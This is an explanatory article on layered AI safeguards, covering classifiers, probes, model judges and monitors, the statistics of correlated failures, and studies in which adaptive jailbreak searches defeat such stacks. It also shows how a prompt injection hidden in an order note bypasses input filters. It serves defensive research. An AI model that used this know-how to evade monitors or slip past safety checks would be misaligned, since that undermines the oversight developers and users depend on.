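# Adversarial robustness of layered AI safeguards: weaknesses between the components

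## What a safeguard stack is and where its parts meet

A safeguard stack is a set of safety components that a developer places around one AI system and runs on the same traffic. Some components are plain word filters, others are trained classifiers or full language models, and the last is often a person. Developers of large language models (programs that generate text and, increasingly, operate other software) stack these components because none is reliable enough alone.

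Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended while someone is trying to make it fail. A stack's robustness depends on the quality of each component and on the interfaces, where one component passes text, a score, a verdict or a permission to another. Two components can each perform as designed and still let an attack through, because one didn't pass the other the evidence needed to stop it.

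Attacks arrive by two main routes. A user may write a jailbreak, a prompt built to get a model past its trained refusals. Someone who never talks to the system may also leave instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read later. If the model treats that text as an instruction, the attack is a prompt injection. OpenAI calls this form indirect, to distinguish it from a user's own attempts to override a developer's instructions.

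### What each component reads and returns

A rule filter is a list of patterns, such as banned phrases or card numbers, that ordinary code compares with a text. It returns a match or no match. It takes almost no compute, but it doesn't interpret meaning, so a paraphrase that contains none of the listed patterns passes.

A guard classifier is a separate trained model that labels prompts or responses as allowed or harmful, usually by producing a score that the developer compares with a threshold. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are public examples. An input classifier reads the request without the answer. An output classifier may have to judge an answer without the request that gives it meaning, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an exchange classifier that reads both together, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

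A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each piece of text. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of harm. Because the guarded model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. But it can use only the information that model represents internally, and it must be trained again for any other model.

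A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to return a verdict on a text or a proposed action. It needs no special training. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, compared purpose-built guard classifiers with Gemma 2, an off-the-shelf Google model given a short prompt with a few worked examples. To their surprise, Gemma 2 did best. The only information a judge has about a case is in its prompt, and an attacker may have written part of that prompt.

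Agents are language models that call tools and work through several steps. An agent can fetch evidence that a classifier would never receive, such as earlier sessions or log files. It returns a report or takes an action, and its permissions limit what it can find. Human reviewers can weigh context that no threshold captures, but they are slow, read a small share of cases, and usually work from a file that software has prepared. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring chain that includes most of these kinds of components and runs from activation probes through a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent to human responders.

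The guarded model is also part of the safeguard stack. Its developer has trained it to refuse some requests, and that refusal is often the first check on the full conversation.

### Three ways to wire them

In a veto stack, any one component can block, so an attack must pass all of them. But a false alarm from any component also causes a false refusal, meaning that a harmless request gets no answer. Adding a component can therefore raise the number of false refusals but cannot lower it.

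A cascade saves money by having a cheap component read everything and a more expensive one read only what the first flags. If the expensive component makes the final decision, the system refuses a request only when both components flag it. This makes the system less likely to refuse harmless requests, but it also lets through any harmful request that the cheap component misses, because the expensive component never checks it.

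In a voting stack, several components judge the same case, and the majority verdict or a weighted sum of their scores decides the outcome. If one component wrongly allows or blocks something, the outcome doesn't necessarily change. An attacker has to fool only enough components to change the decision, while a veto stack requires fooling all of them.

The choice between these wirings partly determines who bears the errors. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent harmful and benign requests to safeguarded configurations of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published document on the model's tests and safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for Sol. Astra also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, compared with about 1% for Sol.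 The model and its safeguards changed together, so the comparison does not show how much any one component contributed to the rise.

### From accidents to attackers

In engineering, defence in depth means using several protections, each meant to hold if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of a nuclear plant, which needs reliable normal operation, surveillance to notice when operation goes wrong, and emergency plans for when surveillance does not help. The usual picture of defence in depth, widely adopted by aviation safety specialists, comes from the psychologist James Reason. He drew protections against accidents as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. McKenzie and colleagues place the origin of defence in depth in cybersecurity, which fits how AI developers now use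 the term, but the diagram they reproduce is adapted from Reason's work on accidents.

AI companies have adopted the term "defense in depth." OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies it to a model's whole life, from sandboxes during research to external release. AI companies have less evidence behind the term than the older industries do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats structured safety arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power as a goal to build towards, and concedes that matching their rigour is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

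The benefit of extra layers depends on their having different weaknesses; Dung and Mai point out that layers which fail in exactly the same conditions add no protection. Shared weaknesses are already a concern with accidents, but they are worse with an attacker, who can choose the conditions, keep whatever worked and try again. The rate at which two components fail together on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together when someone is searching for inputs that defeat both.

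An adaptive attacker knows the defence and searches for inputs that defeat it. McKenzie and colleagues built a veto stack from an input filter, a model and an output filter, and tested it with a set of requests for help with causing catastrophic harm. Existing attacks never succeeded, but an attack they designed to target the layers one after another succeeded in 71% of attempts. The attacker in that test could tell which layer had blocked a failed attempt, which helps an attacker and is also possible in some deployed systems.

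These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that end in a harmful result from the whole system. A related measure, the miss rate, is the share of harmful cases that a component or a stack lets through, usually on a fixed set of examples. An attack success rate applies to a specific pairing of attack and defence, and it depends on how one counts. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests of Astra, for example, OpenAI reports that the model resisted the company's internal automated attacks in 99.79% of queries, an attack success rate of 0.21%. On 1,810 selected attacks from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, and only the Gray Swan figure accounts for repeated attempts, which is more realistic when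 an attacker can retry for free.

Safeguards also change faster than published figures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an adaptive test in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated ones. A low success rate in such a test is evidence only about the attackers used, so it matters how strong they were.

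### Two production stacks

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) groups the company's protections against cyber misuse into refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. The system card describes in more detail how these protections connect.

Every conversation with GPT-6 Astra passes through a two-tier monitor. The first tier consists of fast classifiers, some of which read activations, that check whether content concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the content, the monitor passes it to the second tier, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This is a specially trained language model that sorts responses into a taxonomy of threats and blocks those in high-risk categories. In higher-risk uses, another set of activation classifiers runs while the model is still writing. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming,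 the system pauses the output, and a separate check either confirms the block or lets the output resume.

The monitor is thus a cascade, and together with the model's own refusals it forms a veto stack. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers, and says it does this to decorrelate the two. This is a sensible precaution, but separate training does not by itself show that the two fail on different requests.

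Besides its real-time parts, the stack has a slower part that works on accounts. An account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. The result can change how the model responds, because OpenAI switches the model to a more conservative refusal boundary for accounts it assesses as higher risk. This link exists because single exchanges can be misleading. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into something harmful.

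Two further parts deal with what the model does as an agent. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a protocol called Auto-review has a second model judge certain commands before they run outside a restricted environment. If the second model finds a command unsafe, it blocks the command and sends the agent the verdict and an instruction to avoid similar actions. A separate monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. This monitor runs while the agent works, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues, so the last human reviewer in the chain can be the customer.

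In Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, a probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags to a trained language-model classifier (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). The decision to block combines the verdicts of both, whereas OpenAI describes a second tier that reaches its own finding. Anthropic modelled the arrangement on its constitutional classifiers, a version of which flagged 0.05% of production traffic in the trial by Cunningham and colleagues.

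Permissions in this stack are granted outside the conversation. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme, and approval removes some of the blocks on work such as vulnerability research. Anthropic's listed safeguards against chemical and biological risks include real-time classifiers, access controls on exemptions, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks. Someone who studied only the classifiers would miss how requests become exempt from them.

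Neither company publishes a full description of how its safeguards connect. OpenAI keeps some details in an internal safeguards report because attackers could use them. This secrecy is defensible, but it means outside researchers often have to study the interfaces on stacks they build themselves, as McKenzie and colleagues did with openly available models.

### A support assistant and its interfaces

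In an invented example, an online shop runs a support assistant that can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. Each customer message goes through a rule filter and then a guard classifier. If both pass it, the model reads it and may propose a tool call, such as a refund. A judge reads each proposed call and allows it, denies it or escalates it to a human reviewer. An output classifier reads each draft reply before it goes out.

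That makes six components, counting the model. Seven interfaces connect them:

| From | To | What crosses | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | Guard classifier | The customer's message | Any near-match with a pattern |
| Guard classifier | Model | The message, with permission to proceed | The classifier's score |
| Model | Judge | A proposed tool call and the model's stated reason | Most of the conversation |
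| Judge | Model | A verdict with a short explanation | How close the decision was |
| Judge | Human reviewer | An undecided case, in summary | The records behind the summary |
| Human reviewer | Model | Approval or rejection of the call | What the reviewer did not check |
| Model | Output classifier | The draft reply | The tool calls behind it |

The last column reflects how the shop built this assistant, and another shop could build it differently. For example, passing the guard classifier's score to the judge would take little extra code. The judge currently does not receive that score, so it cannot distinguish a message that scored just under the threshold from one that scored near zero.

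An interface also needs a rule for what happens when a component doesn't respond. If the judge times out on a refund, the surrounding software can let the refund go ahead (a fail-open interface) or block it (a fail-closed interface). The software will do one or the other even if the shop never chose which.

The assistant also exchanges text with the outside. Customers type messages and receive replies or refusals. Less visibly, the model reads order notes, attached documents and forwarded emails when it looks something up. That text arrives through the tools without passing through the rule filter or the guard classifier, so a prompt injection in an order note bypasses two of the six components.

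If the six components stood in a line, each passing its result to the next, there would be five hand-offs, or *n* − 1 for a chain of *n* components. The assistant has seven because the judge and the human reviewer also send results back to the model. If the shop instead used six agents that could all message one another, each agent would have five possible recipients. Messages from the refund agent to the address agent would need separate inspection from messages in the other direction, so there would be 6 × 5 = 30 directed channels, or *n*(*n* − 1) in general. With ten components, the chain has 9 hand-offs and the fully connected group has 90 channels.

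A reviewer can use these numbers to see how many places there are to inspect, but not to measure risk. Most of the 30 channels might carry only order numbers in a fixed format, while one carries free text from customers' emails to the agent that issues refunds.

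## When the failures of two components multiply

The usual argument for adding a second component is that miss rates multiply, so a developer can reduce the overall miss rate without building a better component. Suppose a guard classifier and a judge each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, the judge will miss one in ten of the harmful requests that get past the classifier, so the pair will miss 1%. A third independent component with the same miss rate would reduce that to 0.1%.

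*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, applies this calculation to four of its layers. It assumes miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.045%. When it allows for layers failing together, the result rises to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.3 and 8.2% at 0.7. The 8.2% figure can't follow from the same four rates, because an attack that has to pass all four layers can't succeed more often than it passes the strictest one, which is 5% of the time. But even the 0.8% is about 18 times the original estimate, though only the assumption about correlation changed.

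### The exact formula for two components

Suppose two components read the same cases, and their miss rates on the harmful ones are p₁ and p₂. The share of harmful cases that both miss is exactly

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product that the stacking argument relies on, and the second corrects for failure correlation, φ. The formula can be derived by recording a 1 for each case a component misses and a 0 for each case it catches. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two components' columns of 1s and 0s. Their covariance is P(both miss) − p₁p₂, and a column in which a share p of the entries are 1s has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so rearranging that definition gives the formula exactly.

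If both components miss 10% of cases, the correction for correlation adds φ × 0.09 to the joint miss rate. They jointly miss 1% of cases when φ is 0, 1.9% when it is 0.1, 3.7% when it is 0.3, and the full 10% when it is 1. Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the components miss fewer cases. Two independent components that each miss 1% jointly miss 0.01%, but a φ of only 0.1 raises this about eleven times, to 0.11%.

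Values of φ are hard to compare across pairs of components, because φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. If one component misses 5% of cases and the other 20%, the highest possible φ is about 0.46. At that value, the weaker component misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it catches nothing more. If the miss rates were equal, adding a second component would still bring a good deal of benefit at a φ of 0.46.

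Overlapping errors have the opposite effect on harmless requests. In a veto stack, the false refusal rate is the sum of the two components' false alarm rates minus the share of harmless requests that both flag. Two components that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests will together refuse almost 4% of them if they err independently, but only 2% if they always flag the same ones. Ideally, then, the components would miss different harmful requests but wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

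### Why separately built components fail together

Engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they wanted very reliable software for uses such as flight control. One idea was multi-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Its proponents expected programmers who never spoke to one another to make unrelated mistakes.

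Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work isn't enough. They gave each input a number θ, the proportion of programmers in some large population whose program would fail on it. If a developer picks two programs at random and runs both on one particular input, the chance that both fail is θ². The overall chance is the average of θ² across all inputs, which by a standard identity is

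P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average of θ, which is the failure rate of a typical program, and Var(θ) is its variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. When it is positive, two programs chosen this way fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even though their developers did not copy each other.

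Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are always tossed under the same one, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The tosses are independent within each condition, so the extra percentage point comes entirely from the coins sharing a condition.

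The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy, with θ = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.8. A single component misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 9.8% of all harmful requests, so multiplication predicts that two components will jointly miss about 1.0%. But they miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.4%, giving φ = 0.62. Almost all of these joint misses are hard cases. A third component reduces the joint miss rate to 5.1%, while multiplication predicts 0.1%, and each later component removes only about a fifth of the remaining misses.

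That calculation also assumes the mix of cases stays fixed. An attacker who found out which requests were hard could send only those, and the two components would then jointly miss 64% of them.

A voting stack does worse on the same numbers. Three components deciding by majority miss 9.1% of the harmful requests, slightly fewer than one component misses, but five miss 9.4%, and the rate approaches 10% as the number of components grows. Extra voters make the wrong outcome more likely on any case that most components get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee derived this result for software and found that the best number of versions can be moderate. Adding a component to a veto stack, however, never raises the miss rate.

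They also estimated how far off a designer could be in assuming that programs fail independently. Nobody had measured how difficulty was distributed across inputs, so they invented a distribution in which most inputs were easy for every program. For programs that fail on average 2 times in 10,000, a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion would need five programs if failures were independent, but seventeen under their model.

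Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose a second component has the same proportions of easy and hard requests as in the earlier example, but its hard 10% are completely different requests. The pair then jointly misses only 0.35%, below the 1.0% that multiplication predicts. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches a similar conclusion from a model of redundant hardware, that forced diversity can in theory do better than independence. A developer therefore needs a second component whose hard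 cases differ from the first's, and having another team build the same kind of component doesn't guarantee that.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

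Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced fewer than 130 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. In the statistical test, the result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts.

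Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds. At least two programmers missed one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The common failures that Knight and Leveson examined involved versions from both universities, so the overlap did not come from one university's teaching. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

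However, versions that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same cases. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times. Looking for flaws that two components share is therefore a poor substitute for running both on the same cases.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They concluded that multi-version programming might be less reliable than predicted and that designers might need more versions, but they did not claim that the method was useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

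### Rules and judges for agent actions

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database in one call, so developers often use a rule filter and one or more judges to check each action before it runs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured whether these components miss the same actions.

Yang used 1,119 actions labelled allow, warn or block, and counted misses on the 560 labelled block. The rule component was a set of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a tool that Yang also develops. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and one model each from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. Each judge saw the action's type, tool, content and parameters. Yang hid the human-written descriptions from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of actions labelled block contained a word that revealed the label. No attacker adapted to the components, so the results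 apply only to these sets of actions and not to adaptive attacks.

Multiplying the individual miss rates accurately predicted the joint miss rate for the rule component and a judge, but greatly underestimated it for two judges. The rule component missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, so independent failures would have given a joint miss rate of 1.4%. The two actually missed 1.3% together, or 7 cases. Two judges that each missed 10.5%, or 59 actions, would have missed 1.1% together if their failures were independent. They actually missed 5.2% together, or 29 cases, which is about half of each judge's misses. Solving the exact formula for φ gives roughly −0.02 for the rule component and judge, and 0.43 for the two judges.

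These figures count a case as caught if the component escalated it to a person. Under a stricter count that includes only outright blocks, the median φ was 0.01 for the four pairs of the rule component and a judge, and 0.43 for the six pairs of judges. The correlation was statistically significant in all six judge pairs and in none of the rule pairs.

#### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To make stacks easier to compare, Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent components that would produce the same joint miss rate if each had the stack's typical miss rate. The formula is

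n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges above, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n is about 1.3. In other words, the second judge contributed about a third of what an independent one would have. For the rule component and the judge, n is about 2.1.

On the stricter count, pairs of judges counted as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rule component paired with a judge counted as 1.86 to 2.09. A pair whose misses overlapped completely would count as 1 layer if the two miss rates were equal and slightly more if they differed, up to 1.17 for these pairs. All four judges together counted as only 1.65 layers. They jointly missed 19 of the 560 harmful actions (3.4%), compared with about 0.03% if their misses had been independent.

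Reliability engineers have an older measure of overlap, the beta factor, for which Yang cites the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. It is the probability that a common cause that disables one channel also disables the others. If two identical machines each fail 10% of the time and the beta factor is also 10%, a shared cause disables both 1% of the time, and both fail by coincidence about another 0.8% of the time. The beta factor suits failures with an identifiable shared cause, such as a power supply that feeds both machines. It fits less well when two judges fail on the same actions because those actions are hard to assess, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Because it is a ratio, it does not by itself give the effective number of components in a stack.

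Yang's measure is limited because it describes how much the components' failures overlap but mostly leaves out how many attacks each component misses. Two independent components that each miss half of all attacks get a perfect score of 2, yet together they let 25% of attacks through.

#### Judges from different vendors

Combining judges from different companies, an obvious way to look for different errors, helped little here. Pairs of Claude models scored between 1.22 and 1.32 on the stricter count, while pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored between 1.34 and 1.44. Yang doesn't treat this difference as a clear advantage, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection that used larger batches and didn't record the exact model version.

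For a cleaner test, Yang added a judge from DeepSeek and logged which model answered each request. On the 431 harmful actions the DeepSeek judge covered, its pairs with the other four judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, about the same as the Claude pairs. The GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek pair, which came from different vendors and separate collections, scored 1.26. This agrees with earlier work Yang cites, in which models from different vendors gave the same answer in most cases where both were wrong.

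Yang had difficulty controlling which model acted as judge. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, an older version, Opus 4.8, answered in 50 of 112 batches, and the substitution was usually visible only in the log. Yang therefore collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed versions. The individual miss rates changed a great deal. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the new run. But the judges' misses still overlapped heavily with one another, and hardly at all with those of the rule component. A developer therefore takes more risk by assuming that one judge's measured miss rate will hold after an update than by relying on this pattern of overlap.

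#### What a component adds to a stack

Developers usually report how accurate a component is alone. Yang tested whether that accuracy predicts how much the component adds to existing ones. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges from a set of four, added another component, and counted the harmful actions that the group had missed and the added component blocked. The table gives the totals on the stricter count. An action can count more than once in a total because several groups may have missed it.

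| Component added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra catches across the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rule component | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule component with extra cloud patterns | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule component and the fourth judge had almost the same miss rate on their own, but the rule component added about four times as many new catches. Adding patterns for cloud services reduced the rule component's own miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack. Nearly all of the reduction came from one set of actions, where all four judges had already caught everything the new patterns caught. The list of 50 patterns missed most harmful actions but caught a few that three judges had missed.

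Accuracy still matters, since the least accurate component also added the least. A developer has to know both how often a component is right and whether it is right about the cases the others miss, which depends on the other components in the stack.

#### Unfamiliar cases

The rule component's good results depended heavily on which actions it was tested on. Yang's test set combined three collections. The project had tuned the rules on one and patched them after finding failures in another. On those two, the rule component missed about 6% of harmful actions. The third collection covered subjects such as cloud identity and automated software builds, which the default rules were not designed to cover. The component missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in that collection, or 52.9%.

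On the stricter count, the rule component paired with a judge beat a pair of judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the patched collection, but in only one on the unfamiliar collection. Even if two components fail independently, one that misses 53% of attacks lets through about half of the attacks the other misses.

Yang also tested the rule component and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell-script snippets from another research team's benchmark. Every component missed most of them. The rule component's misses still overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with one another, but the pairs that included the rule component fell only about midway between complete overlap and independence. This result is considerably weaker than the one on Yang's own data, and most of the overlap between rules and judges appeared to come from snippets that were hard for both.

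#### What remained unproven

Finding no correlation between the rule component and the judges does not show that they are independent. Yang decided in advance to call two components independent only if the odds of one missing an action changed by no more than a factor of two when the other missed it. None of the four pairs met this standard. Three pairs had too little data to meet it even if the components had been perfectly independent.

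All four rule pairs passed a second, looser standard, but so did a pair of judges that plainly failed together, so Yang discarded the standard. The proper conclusion is that Yang detected no coupling between the rules and the judges in the main data.

Rare joint failures make any very low miss rate hard to demonstrate. To support a joint miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 representative harmful cases with no joint misses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made this argument for software whose failure could kill people. They found that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates such software needs.

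Yang could not identify why the judges' misses overlapped. One possible reason is that some actions are hard for any judge. To estimate how much this explained, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many other components missed it. Difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which components were used for the score and how Yang counted escalations. Because this range is so wide, the unexplained remainder is weak evidence for any particular shared flaw.

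Another possible explanation for the overlap is that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fool different judges in the same way. If so, disguised actions should get past both judges more often than plain actions of similar difficulty. In Yang's data they did so less often, although the narrower version of the test had at most three joint misses per pair of judges. Developers therefore don't yet know what to change to reduce the overlap between two judges.

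### When alignment techniques share failure modes

The same question arises for alignment techniques, the methods that developers use to make an AI system behave as intended. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where safety is lost only if all ten fail. The risk is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together.

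Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven failure modes, which they define as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The techniques range from training on human feedback to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Some failure modes are specific to one technique. Debate, for example, is more likely to fail if people are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths. Other failure modes could affect very different techniques. If safety measures make a system perform worse, its developer may decline to use them, whatever their design. A sudden jump in capability could also defeat several methods that had worked on weaker systems.

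Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that alignment techniques share many failure modes, though there are notable differences between techniques. If they are right, estimates of AI risk that assume the techniques fail independently are too optimistic. Research priorities would also change. Dung and Mai argue that a technique that fails under different conditions from the others can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails alongside them. But developers can't always combine the techniques they would choose for this reason. Human feedback and interventions on a model's internal representations fit easily into current training, while debate assumes that a model learns its capabilities and its alignment in the same process.

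Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical. It identifies failure modes that techniques share, but it doesn't measure how strongly their failures are correlated. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to a jump in capability without both failing when one occurs. Similarly, the cosine error in Knight and Leveson's experiment seldom made two programs fail on the same case. The comparison can help researchers decide which combinations to test, but it can't give them a value for φ.

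Nor does a positive φ make a second component pointless. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out, correlation shrinks the gain without removing it, provided that the second component blocks something the first lets through. The reduction in the miss rate is

p₁ × (1 − P(second misses | first misses))

where the last term is the share of the first component's misses that the second also misses. An independent judge with a 10.5% miss rate would have caught about 53 of the 59 harmful actions that Yang's first judge missed. The actual second judge caught 30. That still halves the number of misses, which may justify the cost, but a developer who had advertised the multiplied figure would have understated the remaining misses by a factor of almost five.

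The rule component caught 52 of the same 59 actions, almost exactly the number expected if the two components failed independently. But whoever wrote those actions was not trying to avoid the rule component's 174 patterns. An attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

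## What an attacker achieves against the assembled stack

Joint miss rates measured on a fixed set of cases no longer apply once an adaptive attacker changes the cases. Attacking each component separately is closer to what a real attacker does, but it still doesn't predict how well the components resist attack together.

Suppose an attacker wants one harmful answer from a model guarded by a rule filter and a judge. One version of the request gets past the filter, and a different version gets past the judge. Both components therefore fail when tested separately. But if each component blocks the version that gets past the other, neither version gets past both. Another version might, and the developer can find out only by attacking the two components together.

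Alotaibi and Ahmed define three quantities that distinguish these situations. *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is how far two components fail on the same harmful behaviours when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each. It is complete in the example. *Prompt-level co-failure* is how often both components miss the same prompt, which is what the joint-failure formula describes. It is zero for the two versions in the example. The *assembled-stack residual* is the attack success rate against the complete pipeline, which is what a deployer faces.

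The residual can be low even when co-vulnerability is high, because the prompts that defeat one component may not defeat the others. It can also be high when co-failure on existing prompts is low, because a search against the whole stack may find prompts that the separate searches missed. Some components also change the input to later ones, for example by adding an instruction to the prompt.

### Seven components around two small models

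Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven components around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They repeated the study on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, also from 2023, which refuses much more readily. They chose a weak model as the main target because nobody can measure whether two components fail together if one of them never fails.

Two of the components look only at the surface of the text. A likelihood filter flags text to which the target model assigns low probability, and a token-anomaly statistic flags odd-looking text without using any model. Two probes read the target's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. A guard classifier checks both the prompt and the response. A refusal-priming prompt is a standing instruction meant to make the model more likely to refuse. A perturbation aggregator runs the model on four slightly altered copies of the prompt,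 checks whether most of the responses are refusals or answers, and returns one from the majority. For components that used a threshold, Alotaibi and Ahmed set it to block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

The attacks targeted the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. One attack family was a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising prompts. The other used an attacker model, a language model that revises its prompts based on the target's replies. Both searches adapted to the component they faced. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each search three times from different random starting points, giving 300 attempts per component, and used an automated grader to identify which attempts succeeded.

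### The best component depended on the attack

With no components, the genetic search succeeded in 74% of attempts, while the same requests succeeded 7% of the time without an attack. The guard classifier cut the genetic search's success rate to 3%, and the perturbation aggregator cut it to 65%. The other five components made no measurable difference.

| Component in place | Success of the genetic search | Success of the attacker model |
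|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |

Some components that did nothing here look strong against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked none of the prompts from the genetic search but every prompt from an older, precomputed attack, so a developer who had tested it only on the older attack would have called it a complete defence.

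The attacker model succeeded less often than the genetic search against the undefended model, possibly because it tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720. But it succeeded more often than the genetic search against the guard classifier, which its smaller budget can't explain. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the guard classifier flagged the genetic search's prompts as jailbreak attempts but classified many of the attacker model's revised requests as harmless.

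The guard classifier made almost no difference to this attack. About 81% of the attacker model's attempts failed against it, which they cite as evidence that it was still useful, but 78% failed with no component at all. The refusal-priming prompt, which had been useless against the genetic search, did best against this attack, although a search of more than 24 candidates might have got past it. A developer who could use only one component would have chosen a different one depending on which attack they had tested.

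### Comparing an attack with itself

The components' failures appeared strongly related. Across the 15 pairs that exclude the guard classifier, which rarely failed against the genetic search, behaviour-level correlations (φ) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. To see how much of this came from the components, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the three runs of the genetic search against the undefended model with each other. These runs succeeded on many of the same behaviours even without any components, with φ ranging from 0.56 to 0.66 and averaging 0.62. Five pairs of components exceeded that average, by at most 0.026.

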